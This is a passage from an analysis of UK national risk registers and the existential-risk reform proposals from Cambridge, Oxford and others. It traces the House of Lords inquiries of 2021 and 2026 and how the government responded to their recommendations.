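Hilton also complained, with good evidence, that officials fitted worst-case scenarios to what they could plan for, and Ord reprinted the complaint. In 2011 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told MPs that the true worst case for influenza was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those who caught it. Planners considered that almost impossible to prepare for, so they used the 1918 pandemic, which was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". Hilton and Baylon suggested borrowing a method from business and writing two scenarios for each risk, one describing the damage if nobody manages the risk and the other describing the damage that remains after the planned measures. A minister could then have seen how much of the danger from influenza the plan left uncovered.

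Hilton also objected to the NSRA's threshold for inclusion, 1 in 100,000 per year. He pointed out that the Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator, asks nuclear power stations to keep any member of the public's risk of death below the same figure. The chance of a national disaster is equivalent to one person's risk of death if the disaster would kill everyone in the country. At the threshold, each person's annual risk would be 1 in 100,000, and with 70 million people the expected toll would be 700 deaths a year. Officials could leave out such a disaster even though it exposes each person to about as much risk as the regulator will accept from a power station. The comparison is weaker for smaller disasters, because each person's risk is ten times lower if only one person in ten would die.

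The threshold also requires officials to guess how likely an unfamiliar risk is before they can exclude it as too unlikely. Nobody can make such guesses well, and Hilton noted that risk managers in business warn against relying on them.

He extended the five-level impact scale upwards and put Covid-19 at 7 or 8 and the 2008–09 financial crisis at 7. Two disasters in less than twenty years had therefore gone well past the top level, which is strong evidence for a longer scale and requires no assumptions about extinction.

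### Classifying a catastrophe by the system that fails

Avin and colleagues sent the same House of Lords committee a joint submission from the centre. They used "extreme risk" very differently from Hilton, who meant a risk that could kill thousands of people. Even the lowest threshold that Avin and colleagues cited was far higher.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk noted that its founder, Lord Rees, and its research affiliate, Lord Browne, were both members of the committee. Hilton had also worked for Rees on the campaign to set the committee up. Any agreement between the committee and the centre is therefore weaker evidence for the centre's views than agreement from people without these links.

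Avin and colleagues recommended analysing an extreme risk in three steps. Analysts first identify the critical system that the threat would push past its safety limits. A critical system is one that humanity needs in order to survive in its present form, and Avin and colleagues arranged these systems in seven levels, from the physical conditions that make the planet habitable up to institutions and technologies. The analysts then work out how the harm could spread to most of humanity. Finally, they ask why people might fail to prevent it or limit it. The submission includes a pandemic and a climate-driven failure of agriculture as examples:

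| Step | Pandemic | Crop failure |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | The human body: the disease kills a large share of those infected | Agriculture: greenhouse gas emissions severely damage farming |
| Global spread | Transport networks and human contact | The global weather system |
| Failure to prevent or limit | Nobody identifies and contains the disease quickly enough | Conflicting interests allow the damage to continue for a long time |

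A catastrophe needs all three steps, so a government can reduce the danger at whichever is easiest. A disease that kills most of its victims but hardly spreads, for example, remains a local tragedy. In a pandemic, a government can develop treatments, restrict travel or pay for better surveillance. It has fewer options for a crop failure because it can't contain the weather. It would have to make farming hardier, store food or settle the conflicts that keep emissions high.

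A register organised in this way would also show the combined risk of a food shortage from different causes, which a list of hazards would not. Hilton wrote that plant disease, volcanic eruptions, environmental damage and nuclear explosions could each cut the world's food supply by more than 10%, at which point countries might restrict trade. To use invented numbers, if each had a 0.15% chance of causing such a shortage within five years, a list would have four separate entries, all in the register's lowest likelihood band. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to a shortage is about 0.6%, so a single entry for a global food shortage would be in band 2. That entry would also show that one measure, such as a food reserve, helps against all four causes, and that relying on imports leaves a country vulnerable to all of them.

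The government already does some of this. Hilton noted that officials identified food shortages in the NSRA as a common consequence of several risks, though they left the shortages out of the 2020 public register. The 2026 register lists system failures, including failure of the water supply, as well as hazards.

The classification is less useful for setting priorities. It has no scale for likelihood or impact, so an official who has completed all three steps for twenty risks still can't rank them. It also doesn't settle who is responsible. A loss of food would involve the departments for farming, trade, energy and foreign affairs, and a system that several departments share can easily end up with no owner. Avin and colleagues presented the classification as an analytical tool and did not ask the government to rebuild the register around it. It would work best as a second index to the existing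 list.

### The dispute over paragraph 39

In July 2021 the government invited evidence for its promised resilience strategy. The Cabinet Office's *The National Resilience Strategy* (2021) stated that some catastrophic risks, including those from artificial intelligence and biological weapons, needed their own planning. Paragraph 39 covered "existential risks", such as a large meteor strike, which officials considered so improbable that "it may not be practicable for the Government to plan for them". They wrote that other organisations could watch for changes in the likelihood, and named Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which they called the "Centre for Existential Risk".

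Eight of the centre's researchers responded on 27 September, the last day for submissions. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) welcomed much of the document but called the position in paragraph 39 untenable. They argued that a low probability does not by itself make planning pointless. The chance of a large asteroid strike in the next century may be one in a million, yet the American and European space agencies both have planetary defence programmes.

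They also denied that most of these risks are so unlikely. They cited an estimate that the chance of nuclear war may be as high as 1.17% a year, which would give a child born today a nearly 60% chance of seeing one in their lifetime. Over five years, that is about 5.7%, enough to put nuclear war in the same likelihood band as disease X in the 2026 register. But the estimate is at the high end, and it covers any nuclear war, including one that humanity would recover from. It therefore shows that a global catastrophe may be fairly likely, but not that an existential one may be.

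The Cambridge researchers cited research that gave a 10% chance of more than 6°C of warming by 2100 if greenhouse gases reached 700 parts per million. Milder warming is also harmful and far more likely, so policies to limit it are worth having anyway, and they also reduce the extreme risk. A government can accept this argument without judging how likely extreme warming is. The researchers conceded that a few dangers, such as supernovae, may be too rare to plan for.

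Much of this disagreement was over the meaning of "existential", which the Cabinet Office used for disasters that were almost certain not to happen. The researchers used the word in its academic sense, which has nothing to do with likelihood, and applied it to some pandemics and to artificial intelligence that does not share human values. The Cabinet Office had already listed biological and artificial intelligence risks as catastrophic risks that needed planning, so the two sides were closer than paragraph 39 suggests. They still differed over scale, because the Cabinet Office's definition of a catastrophic risk was broad enough to include severe flooding.

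Maas and colleagues, whom officials had given the role of lookouts, also asked what the government would do if the centre reported a sudden rise in the likelihood of a catastrophe. Relying on university researchers for warnings has another weakness, because universities can close research centres, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

### Which recommendations were requests

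The Cambridge documents mix requests to the government with descriptions of the centre's own research. A statement can fairly count as a request if it names an action that ministers or officials could take and that an outsider could later check. These are the main requests on categories, long-term assessment, foresight and institutions. "HMG" stands for Her Majesty's Government.

| Subject | What the government should do | Wording | Source |
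|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Define global catastrophic and existential risks in the strategy's glossary | "we recommend HMG expands this Glossary" | Maas and colleagues |
| Categories | Treat reducing these risks as part of national resilience policy | "clarify and reconfigure its approach to existential and catastrophic risks" | Maas and colleagues |
| Long-term assessment | Include low-probability and emerging risks in the NSRA | "Ensure the NSRA captures high-uncertainty risks" | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
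| Long-term assessment | Lengthen the NSRA's horizon | "Expanding the timeline of the NSRA well beyond two years" | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| Long-term assessment | Explain how the strategy will work after 2030 | "clarifies the Strategy's long-term orientation and relevance" | Maas and colleagues |
| Foresight | Set up a permanent red team | "creating a dedicated red team to conduct frequent scenario exercises" | Maas and colleagues |
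| Foresight | Track progress in artificial intelligence | "We recommend HMG invests in policies to improve foresight" | Maas and colleagues |
| Institutions | Appoint a Chief Risk Officer with a supporting unit | "Establish a government Chief Risk Officer (CRO) and associated unit" | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| Institutions | Make one body responsible for all biological threats | "HMG should adopt the Recommendation" | Maas and colleagues |
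| Institutions | Consult citizens' assemblies on which risks to reduce | "Participatory methodologies, such as a Citizens' Assembly, should be adopted" | Maas and colleagues |

Several of these requests, including the red team and the single body for biological threats, came from *Future Proof*. Maas and colleagues cited it for both and also endorsed its proposal for a Chief Risk Officer. The requests on definitions, paragraph 39 and citizens' assemblies were the submission's own.

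Toby Ord, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Angus Mercer made the longer-term proposals in the companion briefing, which they signed for the Oxford institute, the Cambridge centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They mostly restated the three lines of defence. Once Britain had put its own system in order, they also wanted it to arrange annual meetings of chief risk officers from different countries and to work with Australia, Japan and New Zealand towards a treaty on extreme risks.

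Avin and colleagues made fewer requests that pass the test. They told the House of Lords committee to "expand capacity" for foresight and horizon scanning, but the committee has no such capacity in government and could only pass the idea on to ministers. Much of the rest is advice on research methods. For example, the centre uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts study a question, discuss it as a group and then make separate estimates, which the organisers combine. It has also built software that searches new publications for work on catastrophic risk. Officials could copy either method, but Avin and colleagues did not say which office should do so or by when.

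### The government's answer

The UK Government's *Public Response to Resilience Strategy* covered all 385 submissions in four pages. Officials said they had "reviewed, catalogued, and shared" the submissions with policy teams, and reported the main themes. They did not discuss existential or catastrophic risk, paragraph 39 or any of the Cambridge proposals. They reported that 268 respondents, or 82%, thought the government could do more to assess risk, presumably including the centre, which had answered yes to that question.

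The 2021 submission therefore gets the grade *unanswered* for direct response. This is common in a large consultation and does not show that nobody read the submission. The government later acted on some ideas that both the centre and *Future Proof* had proposed, such as the red team, but its response does not connect those actions to Cambridge.

### Criticism from inside the field

Later in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a long critique of their own field. Cremer worked at the Oxford institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre, both of which the Cabinet Office had named as lookouts. Cremer and Kemp (2021) mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that humans should use technology to transcend their biology, that the best future is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the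 far future should often decide what people do now.

Cremer and Kemp argued that these beliefs distort how researchers classify risks. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk partly as a threat to humanity's "potential for desirable future development", and he counted a permanent halt in technological progress as one form. On that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, like extinction. Cremer and Kemp also called the line between existential and merely global catastrophes arbitrary, because nobody knows enough about how societies recover to say which disasters would be permanent.

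They also complained that listing hazards and asking whether any single one could kill everyone leads researchers to favour the hazards with the most complete story, even a speculative one, and to overlook combinations. Their example was a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, which may look fairly safe by itself. But if a war or a volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for long enough, the suppressed warming would return very quickly.

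Cremer and Kemp's other main criticism was that the field is undemocratic, because a small group at a few elite universities, funded by very rich donors, advises governments on dangers that affect everyone. They wanted citizens' assemblies to debate the field's policy proposals and ordinary people to approve them. They also feared that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. They cited a study of natural disasters that found more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster.

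Cremer and Kemp anticipated several replies, including that academics only explore ideas while others make the decisions. They answered that the field already has political influence, and mentioned that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had referred to Ord. Maas and colleagues had called the same kind of attention "heartening" when Johnson quoted Ord at the United Nations. The Cambridge researchers could not claim to be only exploring ideas, since they wrote their submissions to change policy.

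A better reply is that almost everyone thinks extinction would be bad, whatever they believe about technology or the far future. Cremer and Kemp largely accepted this, but said that this agreement ends when researchers go beyond extinction to lost potential. Ord's answer is to make humanity safe first and decide later what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp objected that a government can't choose which dangers to reduce without already deciding which futures to avoid. They are right, but the difficulty is small for a risk register, because its entries cover deaths, damage and disruption that nearly everyone wants to prevent.

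The criticism does apply to the submissions' definition. Avin and colleagues used Bostrom's wording, as did Maas and colleagues, who asked the government to put it in an official glossary. Civil servants would then have had to decide which kinds of future development are desirable. Cremer and Kemp proposed studying catastrophes and extinction separately from the ethics of the future, and a glossary could easily do the same by defining the terms by deaths and the prospects of recovery. None of the requests in the table would need to change. The distinction between existential and global catastrophic risks also matters little here, because the researchers asked the government to include both.

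The complaint about hazard lists is mostly misplaced. Cremer and Kemp named the three-step classification as one of the few alternatives, though they thought researchers had hardly used it and that it ignored the harm a response can do. They were right about the harm, because the last step covers why prevention might fail but not the harm it might do, which was a central question about lockdowns during Covid-19. Even Maas and colleagues returned to separate headings for biology, artificial intelligence and defence in their detailed recommendations.

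The submissions are mixed on democracy. They stress global justice, and Maas and colleagues proposed citizens' assemblies, citing work on public involvement that Cremer had co-written. They also warned against giving the government more emergency powers without more oversight, some months before *Democratising Risk* appeared. But the requests came from eight specialists, and they wanted assemblies to inform ministers, whereas Cremer and Kemp wanted the public's approval.

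For a national register, the milder version seems right. The public has a strong claim to decide which risks to accept and how much to pay to reduce them, but it has less to contribute to estimating the likelihood of a laboratory leak. Cremer and Kemp disagreed, citing a mathematical model in which a diverse group solves problems more accurately than a uniform group of better individuals. But the model assumes that everyone in the group has some skill at the problem, and a randomly chosen citizen may have none in laboratory safety.

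### Making emergency supplies

In April 2026 the centre sent evidence to a new House of Lords inquiry into national resilience. Nikolai Kazantsev's part of it is much narrower than the earlier submissions. It covers how quickly British factories could switch to making emergency products such as protective equipment, test kits and ventilators when stockpiles run out and suppliers can't deliver. Clare Hall, his Cambridge college, described his evidence in *Dr Nikolai Kazantsev contributes to House of Lords inquiry on national resilience* (2026).

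Despite its large industrial base, Britain suffered severe delays in getting protective equipment during Covid-19 because manufacturers could not produce enough of the components for masks, gowns and gloves. Kazantsev used a computer model of the healthcare system to argue that ready-made designs and better knowledge of the supply chain could have reduced the harm. For each emergency product, he proposed certifying in advance several designs that local firms could make quickly. Officials would also keep an up-to-date map of the firms able to make and assemble the parts, and use artificial intelligence to compare production options during a crisis.

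The plan is a practical way to address the last step of the centre's classification, the failure to limit harm, and it does not depend on predicting the next pathogen. It would also be easy to check whether the government has certified designs and a current map of suppliers. The plan's main limit is the severity of the pandemic it can handle. It needs working factories, electricity and enough healthy staff, so it suits a pandemic like Covid-19 or one a few times worse, but a disease that killed a tenth of the population could shut down those factories.

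## Two House of Lords inquiries and the government's replies

Hilton, Ord and the Cambridge researchers all sent evidence to the House of Lords inquiry that produced *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. Parliament was a useful route for them because the government formally answers a select committee's report, and a minister then has to defend the answer in debate. A second Lords committee reported on the subject in November 2026. Both committees found the country badly prepared for large emergencies, but neither asked for everything the reformers wanted. The first also thought the government should put less effort into forecasting particular disasters and more into coping with any of them, a view in tension with proposals to add risks to the register.

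### Members and witnesses

The first inquiry's chair, Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, said Lord Rees had proposed it after the chaotic early response to Covid-19. In the later debate on the report, the minister said Rees had "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" it (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). Of the twelve members, Rees, Lord Browne and Lord Triesman declared ties to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

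The House of Lords committee received 99 written submissions and questioned 85 witnesses between November 2020 and June 2021. The witnesses included Simon Beard from the Cambridge centre, and Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Most witnesses had no connection with existential-risk research. Among them were insurers, local emergency planners, a mountain rescue trainer, retired military commanders and three novelists. Members also spoke privately with two successive ministers about changes to the NSRA, so some of the members' influence may not appear in the public record.

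One member told the Lords in 2023 that they had joined the committee hoping to tackle extreme and existential risks, particularly from technologies such as artificial intelligence. But the committee found that the system rarely covered risks more than two years ahead, and much of its report is about routine emergency planning.

### What the committee recommended

The committee wanted a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment" to replace the NSRA. Officials would organise it around the common consequences of emergencies, such as a loss of power, and link each risk to plans and exercises. They would add a smaller list of risks that have very high consequences or need specialised planning. They would also write several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and some scenarios in which one failure sets off others.

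The NSRA then assessed risks over the next two years. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended this by saying that officials can describe a risk with more nuance over a shorter period. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". The committee recommended assessing every risk over five years, with annual updates and more frequent ones for fast-changing risks. It also wanted a 15-year assessment of chronic risks, unlikely risks, the most significant risks and those with unpredictable timing. Most extreme risks would meet at least one of these criteria.

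The committee asked for a second matrix that plots impact against vulnerability, alongside the existing matrix of impact and likelihood. Members doubted that the existing matrix was very reliable, because its estimates of likelihood could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

They also wanted officials to use a system developed by Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, that sorts risks by nine characteristics into six classes with names from Greek mythology. A "Damocles" risk, such as an accident at a large chemical plant, is very damaging but unlikely. With a "Pythia" risk, such as human interference in an ecosystem, both the likelihood and the damage are highly uncertain. A conventional matrix requires a score for both, which makes a Pythia risk look better understood than it is. Renn's classes show the uncertainty. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of his system. The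 committee conceded that the names might confuse people.

The committee directed some of its strongest criticism at secrecy. Its members had read the less secret version of the NSRA and concluded that much of it should be public. Ian Lisk, who chaired a group of public bodies that checks the assessment of natural hazards, said some of those bodies lacked the clearance to review the whole assessment. The committee asked the government to publish everything in the less secret version except what would directly endanger national security.

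The committee's main institutional proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, audit departments, commission research and publish its own analysis, with advice from a standing council of experts. Ord had divided this work between a risk officer inside government and an institute outside it. A single office is simpler, but it would both set the standards and judge how well they worked. The committee also wanted ministers to sign off the annual reports on the office's audits, which is odd because the office was meant to challenge ministers.

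Rees later told the Lords, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the committee had recommended a statutory institute modelled on the Climate Change Committee. The committee's recommendation was for a "non-departmental body" and didn't mention an institute or a statute. A new joint select committee would have scrutinised the country's risk planning and the work of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, and each House would have debated the NSRA once a year.

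The committee blamed the Treasury for discouraging spending on prevention. It cited research that put the benefits of reducing disaster risk at about four times the cost on average. It also asked for a spending target for resilience and a register of ageing infrastructure.

### Where the recommendations came from

The table compares the main recommendations with the evidence the House of Lords committee cited for them. A citation shows that members found a witness useful on some point, but they may not have taken the recommendation from that witness, and they may have borrowed ideas from evidence they never cited.

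| Recommendation | Evidence cited | How closely the evidence matches |
|---|---|---|
| An office under a Chief Risk Officer | Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister; Tim Stone of the Nuclear Industry Association; Brian Collins of the National Preparedness Commission | They wanted an independent body, but the passages cited do not mention a risk officer |
| Five-year and 15-year assessments | Vallance; Lord Harris; Carina Fearnley of University College London | They criticised short horizons but did not propose these figures |
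| A matrix of impact and vulnerability | Kristen MacAskill, a Cambridge engineer; Jim Hall of Oxford and colleagues | MacAskill wanted to replace likelihood with capability, and Hall wanted to find weak points in infrastructure |
| Several scenarios for a risk | Vallance and two former chief scientific advisers | Close |
| A focus on common consequences | Letwin; Sir David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman of Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication; Resilience First, a business group | Close |
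| More use of foresight methods | Beard; Millett; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Close, though Beard warned against the "hype" |
| More international agreements on risk | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Nelson; Vallance | Close |

The recommendation for a Chief Risk Officer is the hardest to trace. *Future Proof* had proposed a post with the same name six months earlier, and both Ord and Hilton had sent the committee written evidence, so members had very probably come across the idea. But the paragraphs before the recommendation cite nobody from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience or the two university centres. The report shows at most that the committee reached a similar conclusion and credited other people for the argument.

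The committee's attributions need checking, because two of them do not match their footnotes. The committee attributes its most forceful appeal for an independent statutory body to Spiegelhalter, but the footnote cites Letwin's evidence, from a session in which Spiegelhalter did not appear. It also credits Spiegelhalter with a call for a red team, but the footnote cites Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service.

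The existential-risk researchers deserve clearer credit for the recommendations on foresight and international cooperation, which were among the least specific and which the government accepted. Their most important contribution may have been Millett's warning that people focus too much on likelihood and set aside rare events too large to ignore. The committee cited it shortly before concluding that the NSRA was unsuitable for unlikely, high-impact risks. Several other witnesses had made similar criticisms, so the Oxford institute deserves only part of the credit for that conclusion.

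### The government's reply

The government replied on 17 March 2022, nearly fifteen weeks after the report came out. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the report's "spirit", accepted many recommendations, promised to consider others and rejected two. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee could not press them because it had ceased to exist when it published its report.

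The Cabinet Office rejected only two of the report's recommendations, but it answered others by saying it "agrees with the principle", which committed it to much less than acceptance. It gave that answer on the new office and the spending target, two of the proposals that would have moved power or money. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of the report's success. Several members nonetheless took the low number as a success when the Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023, and Arbuthnot added that the two rejected recommendations were not central. In the same debate, Lord Berkeley complained that agreeing in principle amounted to carrying on as before, and Baroness Brinton, a former Liberal Democrat health spokesperson, warned that it would let ministers dilute the recommendations.

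Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the Cabinet Office minister, said that day that the government had chosen not to create a new body, but was acting on the spirit of the proposal through a stronger centre and clearer ownership of risks by departments. Browne asked about a statutory body like the Climate Change Committee and urged ministers to consider the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's response to their new Framework. Neville-Rolfe replied that existing committees were the best way to hold departments to account. She also announced that the government had appointed a head of resilience, which surprised at least one peer. Browne later dated the appointment to June, so Neville-Rolfe may have meant the director of the new Resilience Directorate.

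The grades below reflect what the government had done by July 2026. The grades for the 15-year assessment, the spending target and the infrastructure register are based on its answers in 2022 and 2023.

| Recommendation | What the government did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a ministerial subcommittee on resilience | Set one up under the National Security Council | Adopted |
| Publish the NSRA except where national security forbids it | Brought the public register into line with the NSRA, minus a little sensitive material | Adopted |
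| Train ministers and officials, and use foresight more | Ran courses in foresight, but only explored emergency planning lessons for ministers | Adapted |
| Work with other countries on disease surveillance | Supported a World Health Organization network | Adapted |
| Extend the horizon to five years | Did so for accidents and natural hazards, but kept two years for malicious acts | Adapted |
| Plot impact against vulnerability | Kept the old matrix and assessed response capabilities separately | Adapted |
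| List the highest-consequence risks separately | Kept one list, with joint boards for its catastrophic risks | Adapted |
| Hold yearly debates and create a joint select committee | Introduced an annual statement and relied on existing committees | Adapted |
| Add a 15-year assessment | Expressed sympathy but kept the main focus on five years | Acknowledged |
| Use several scenarios for a risk | Began a review, with any changes due from 2027 | Acknowledged |
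| Set a spending target for resilience | Agreed with the principle and left investment to departments | Acknowledged |
| Create an independent office under a Chief Risk Officer | Chose not to create a new body | Declined |
| Keep a register of ageing infrastructure | Would not commit to one | Declined |

The recommendation for a subcommittee was easy to adopt because the government had already set one up when it replied. The government had disbanded the previous subcommittee in July 2019, about six months before the pandemic.

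The government made a larger concession by publishing more of the NSRA. This mostly gave the committee the openness it wanted, but the committee had also wanted a shorter document, and the added material has increased the public list to 87 standalone entries. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, had told members that the 2020 register, with 38 risks, was already too complex to guide spending.

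The Cabinet Office said that it had already identified many of the improvements through its own reviews. It had also commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the NSRA's method. But Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary who sat on the committee, said that neither the ministers nor the officials who gave evidence had shown suitable urgency about the problems. Both accounts could be true, since officials can know of a fault for years and fix it only after a critical report. Neville-Rolfe said that the committee's recommendations and the academy's review had both informed the new NSRA.

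### General resilience or a list of disasters

The House of Lords committee agreed with the reformers about many of the NSRA's faults but drew a different conclusion. It argued that the government should move away from trying to forecast and reduce discrete risks and towards building a society that can absorb and recover from almost any shock. Tim Watson, a cyber security professor at Warwick University, thought officials should do more than list specific dangers. He warned that preparing too closely for listed dangers often leaves a country less able to handle anything else. Letwin thought Britain was weakest at dealing with events it had failed to prevent or predict.

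Ord had used the 2010 eruption in Iceland to show that officials pay too much attention to recent events. The ash closed about 300 European airports and cost airlines $1.7 billion. The committee noted that the register's entry on volcanoes still concentrated on Iceland ten years later.

If this argument is right, a longer list achieves little. The next disaster may still be missing from it, and each new entry takes attention from the rest. Many entries also have the same effects, so adding another cause would do little to improve preparations. A solar storm, a cyber attack and sabotage could each black out much of the country, and hospitals would need generators and fuel in every case.

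General preparation also depends less on estimates of likelihood. Arbuthnot complained in the debate that the government had changed its rating for a solar storm like the one in 1859 from once in 100 years to once in 200, because no such storm had occurred since. The change was more reasonable than he suggested, since the absence of such storms is weak evidence for the lower rate. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of 163 years without one is about 19% at the higher rate and 44% at the lower. But the change would barely have affected planning, because it reduces the five-year estimate from 4.9% to 2.5%, and both figures are in band 3 of the present register. Arbuthnot's better point was that a government should ask whether it would want the country to survive such an event.

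Viscount Thurso, another member, told the Lords that Britain had suffered three extreme events in 22 years: the financial crisis, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. He expected three more in the next twenty years, none of which anyone would have predicted. The pandemic doesn't support his point because, as he acknowledged, a pandemic was at the top of the register. The government's mistake was to prepare for the wrong disease, which better assessment might have corrected.

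Rees gave the best argument in the debate for assessing risks separately. He wanted a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable, because money for precautions is limited. He also thought the government should plan perhaps 20 years ahead for threats that grow each year, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks. Even general readiness requires someone to decide how large an emergency to prepare for, and so how many beds, generators or weeks of food are enough.

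Officials already make that decision partly from the NSRA. They take the consequences that its risks share, and the largest plausible scale and duration of each consequence, and combine them into planning assumptions for the whole country. If the assessment leaves out the worst pandemics, the general plans will be too small for them. A separate study of extreme risks could therefore improve general resilience without adding any entries to the ordinary register.

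A plan for one specific disaster is better than general preparation only if that disaster accounts for a large enough share of expected losses. Suppose, for illustration, that the same money could either cut the losses from every disaster by 10% or cut the losses from one disaster by half. The specific plan is better only if that disaster accounts for more than a fifth of all expected losses. Few entries on a list of 87 could account for that much, which supports the committee. But an extreme pandemic might, because the rarest and worst outcomes can account for most of the expected deaths. However, this argument relies on estimates of very rare events, which the committee trusted least.

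The need for prevention is a stronger reply because it does not depend on such precise numbers. Laboratory controls might stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen, but spare generators would not. Sir Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the government used its risk assessment too much for managing emergencies and clearing up afterwards, and too little for preventing them. When humanity could not recover from a disaster, almost all the useful work is prevention, which has to be aimed at a particular cause.

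The general argument is therefore a good argument against a longer list, but a much weaker one against a short, separate assessment of the worst risks. The committee seems to have partly accepted this, since it asked for such a short list to accompany its assessment of common consequences. But it defined extreme risk broadly, so officials could have followed the recommendation and still filled the list with blackouts and floods.

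### The 2026 inquiry

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, is mostly about hostile states, fragile supply chains and an unprepared public. The committee called the government complacent. It found that Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics and lost its last antibiotic factory in 2025. Nine retailers account for about 94.5% of the food sold through supermarkets.

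The committee's first aim was to raise responsibility for resilience to a higher level of government. It recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a Chief Resilience Officer at the rank of permanent secretary (normally the most senior civil servant in a department), and an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister. That rank would address Lord Harris's complaint in 2023 that the resilience director was too junior to get other departments to listen. The new officer would support a minister, whereas the Chief Risk Officer proposed by the 2021 committee would have run a body outside the departments. The 2026 committee does not ask for an independent institute in its summary.

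The earlier committee had decided against a resilience minister because Letwin persuaded it that such a minister would lack both money and the rank to challenge the chancellor. A Cabinet seat partly meets this objection, and having the prime minister make the annual statement might also help, but the chancellor would still control the money. Rees had already moved some way towards the idea by 2023, when he supported both a Cabinet minister for resilience and an independent institute. The two proposals work well together, since the minister could argue for money and the institute could report on whether the spending had achieved anything.

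The House of Lords National Resilience Committee complained that most plans deal with one emergency at a time. It wanted the government to prepare for a "polycrisis", in which several emergencies happen together or set each other off. This is hard to do with a list, because the 87 standalone risks in the present register make 3,741 possible pairs, far too many for officials to write a plan for each. The committee recommended measures that would help in many combinations of emergencies, including a legal duty on companies and public services to run regular stress tests, more varied sources of food and medicine, and new domestic manufacturing.

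The manufacturing proposal has much the same purpose as Kazantsev's evidence from Cambridge about emergency supplies. The summary does not attribute its recommendations to any witnesses, and the resemblance alone does not show that he influenced the proposal.

The summary covers extreme risks in the reformers' sense only briefly. It mentions "potentially catastrophic risks" and a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that artificial intelligence is "supercharging" dangers from cyber attacks to biological weapons. But none of its listed recommendations would create a catastrophic-risk category, lengthen the NSRA's horizon or change how officials assess chronic risks. The long-term effort the committee calls for is a lasting change in how citizens prepare for emergencies.

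It is too early to judge the government on any of this. By 5 December 2026 the report had been out for only nineteen days, and the 2021 committee waited more than five times as long for the government's reply.

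## What changed in the UK register's categories and time horizons

Reformers have asked for the UK register to have a separate category for catastrophic risks and an assessment horizon of at least ten years. The House of Lords committee of 2021 and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both wanted officials to assess some risks over 15 years or more, and both suggested a separate list for some of the worst risks. No edition from 2020 to 2026 has either feature, although the horizon did lengthen, but only to five years. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers a longer period, and ministers now cite it when asked for a longer view.

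### Four editions compared

| Edition | Number of risks | Horizon | Worst-case rule | What the government published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38 | Two years in the NSRA behind it | Reasonable worst-case scenario | Broad categories at average positions, with some chronic risks among them |
| 2023 | 89 | Five years, or two for malicious acts | Worst plausible version, without highly unlikely variations | Most of the NSRA's entries, with the most sensitive grouped or withheld and chronic risks removed |
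| 2025 | 89 | Unchanged | Unchanged | The same, plus the names of 26 chronic risks |
| 2026 | 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios | Unchanged | Unchanged | The same, plus a short guide; the chronic analysis was already public |

The published totals are a poor guide to how many risks the government assesses. The classified assessment behind the 38 categories of 2020 already had about 130 risks, so the jump to 89 probably came mostly from officials splitting merged categories and releasing entries they had withheld. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), officials added seven risks between 2025 and 2026 and removed one, the loss of Russian gas supplies. That raised the total from 89 to 95, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

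"Linked scenarios" seem to be extra versions of risks already on the list, not disasters that set each other off. Officials give such versions the same number and different letters, as with river, coastal and surface water flooding, and the 2026 matrix has exactly eight additional lettered entries. Reformers who asked for several scenarios per risk wanted more extreme versions of the same disaster, but none of the additional entries that can be identified is one.

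With the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials also began updating individual risks whenever the evidence changed, without waiting for a full reassessment. That edition lists eleven changes, all to existing entries, such as a higher likelihood for disruption to oil trade routes and a higher impact for African swine fever. Faster updating is useful for such risks but doesn't help with risks that have no entry.

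The 2023 edition brought the largest gain in openness of the four. HM Government said it had left information out only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. It still grouped the most sensitive risks and plotted each group at its average score. This practice had hidden the worst scenarios in 2020, but in 2023 it applied to far fewer entries. Publishing more has had a limited effect on readers so far. The Business Continuity Institute's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reported that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry registers when they look for new threats. Only 3.4% of the practitioners surveyed called a pandemic or similar disease a top concern for the next five to ten years, although a pandemic has one of the two worst positions on the government's matrix.

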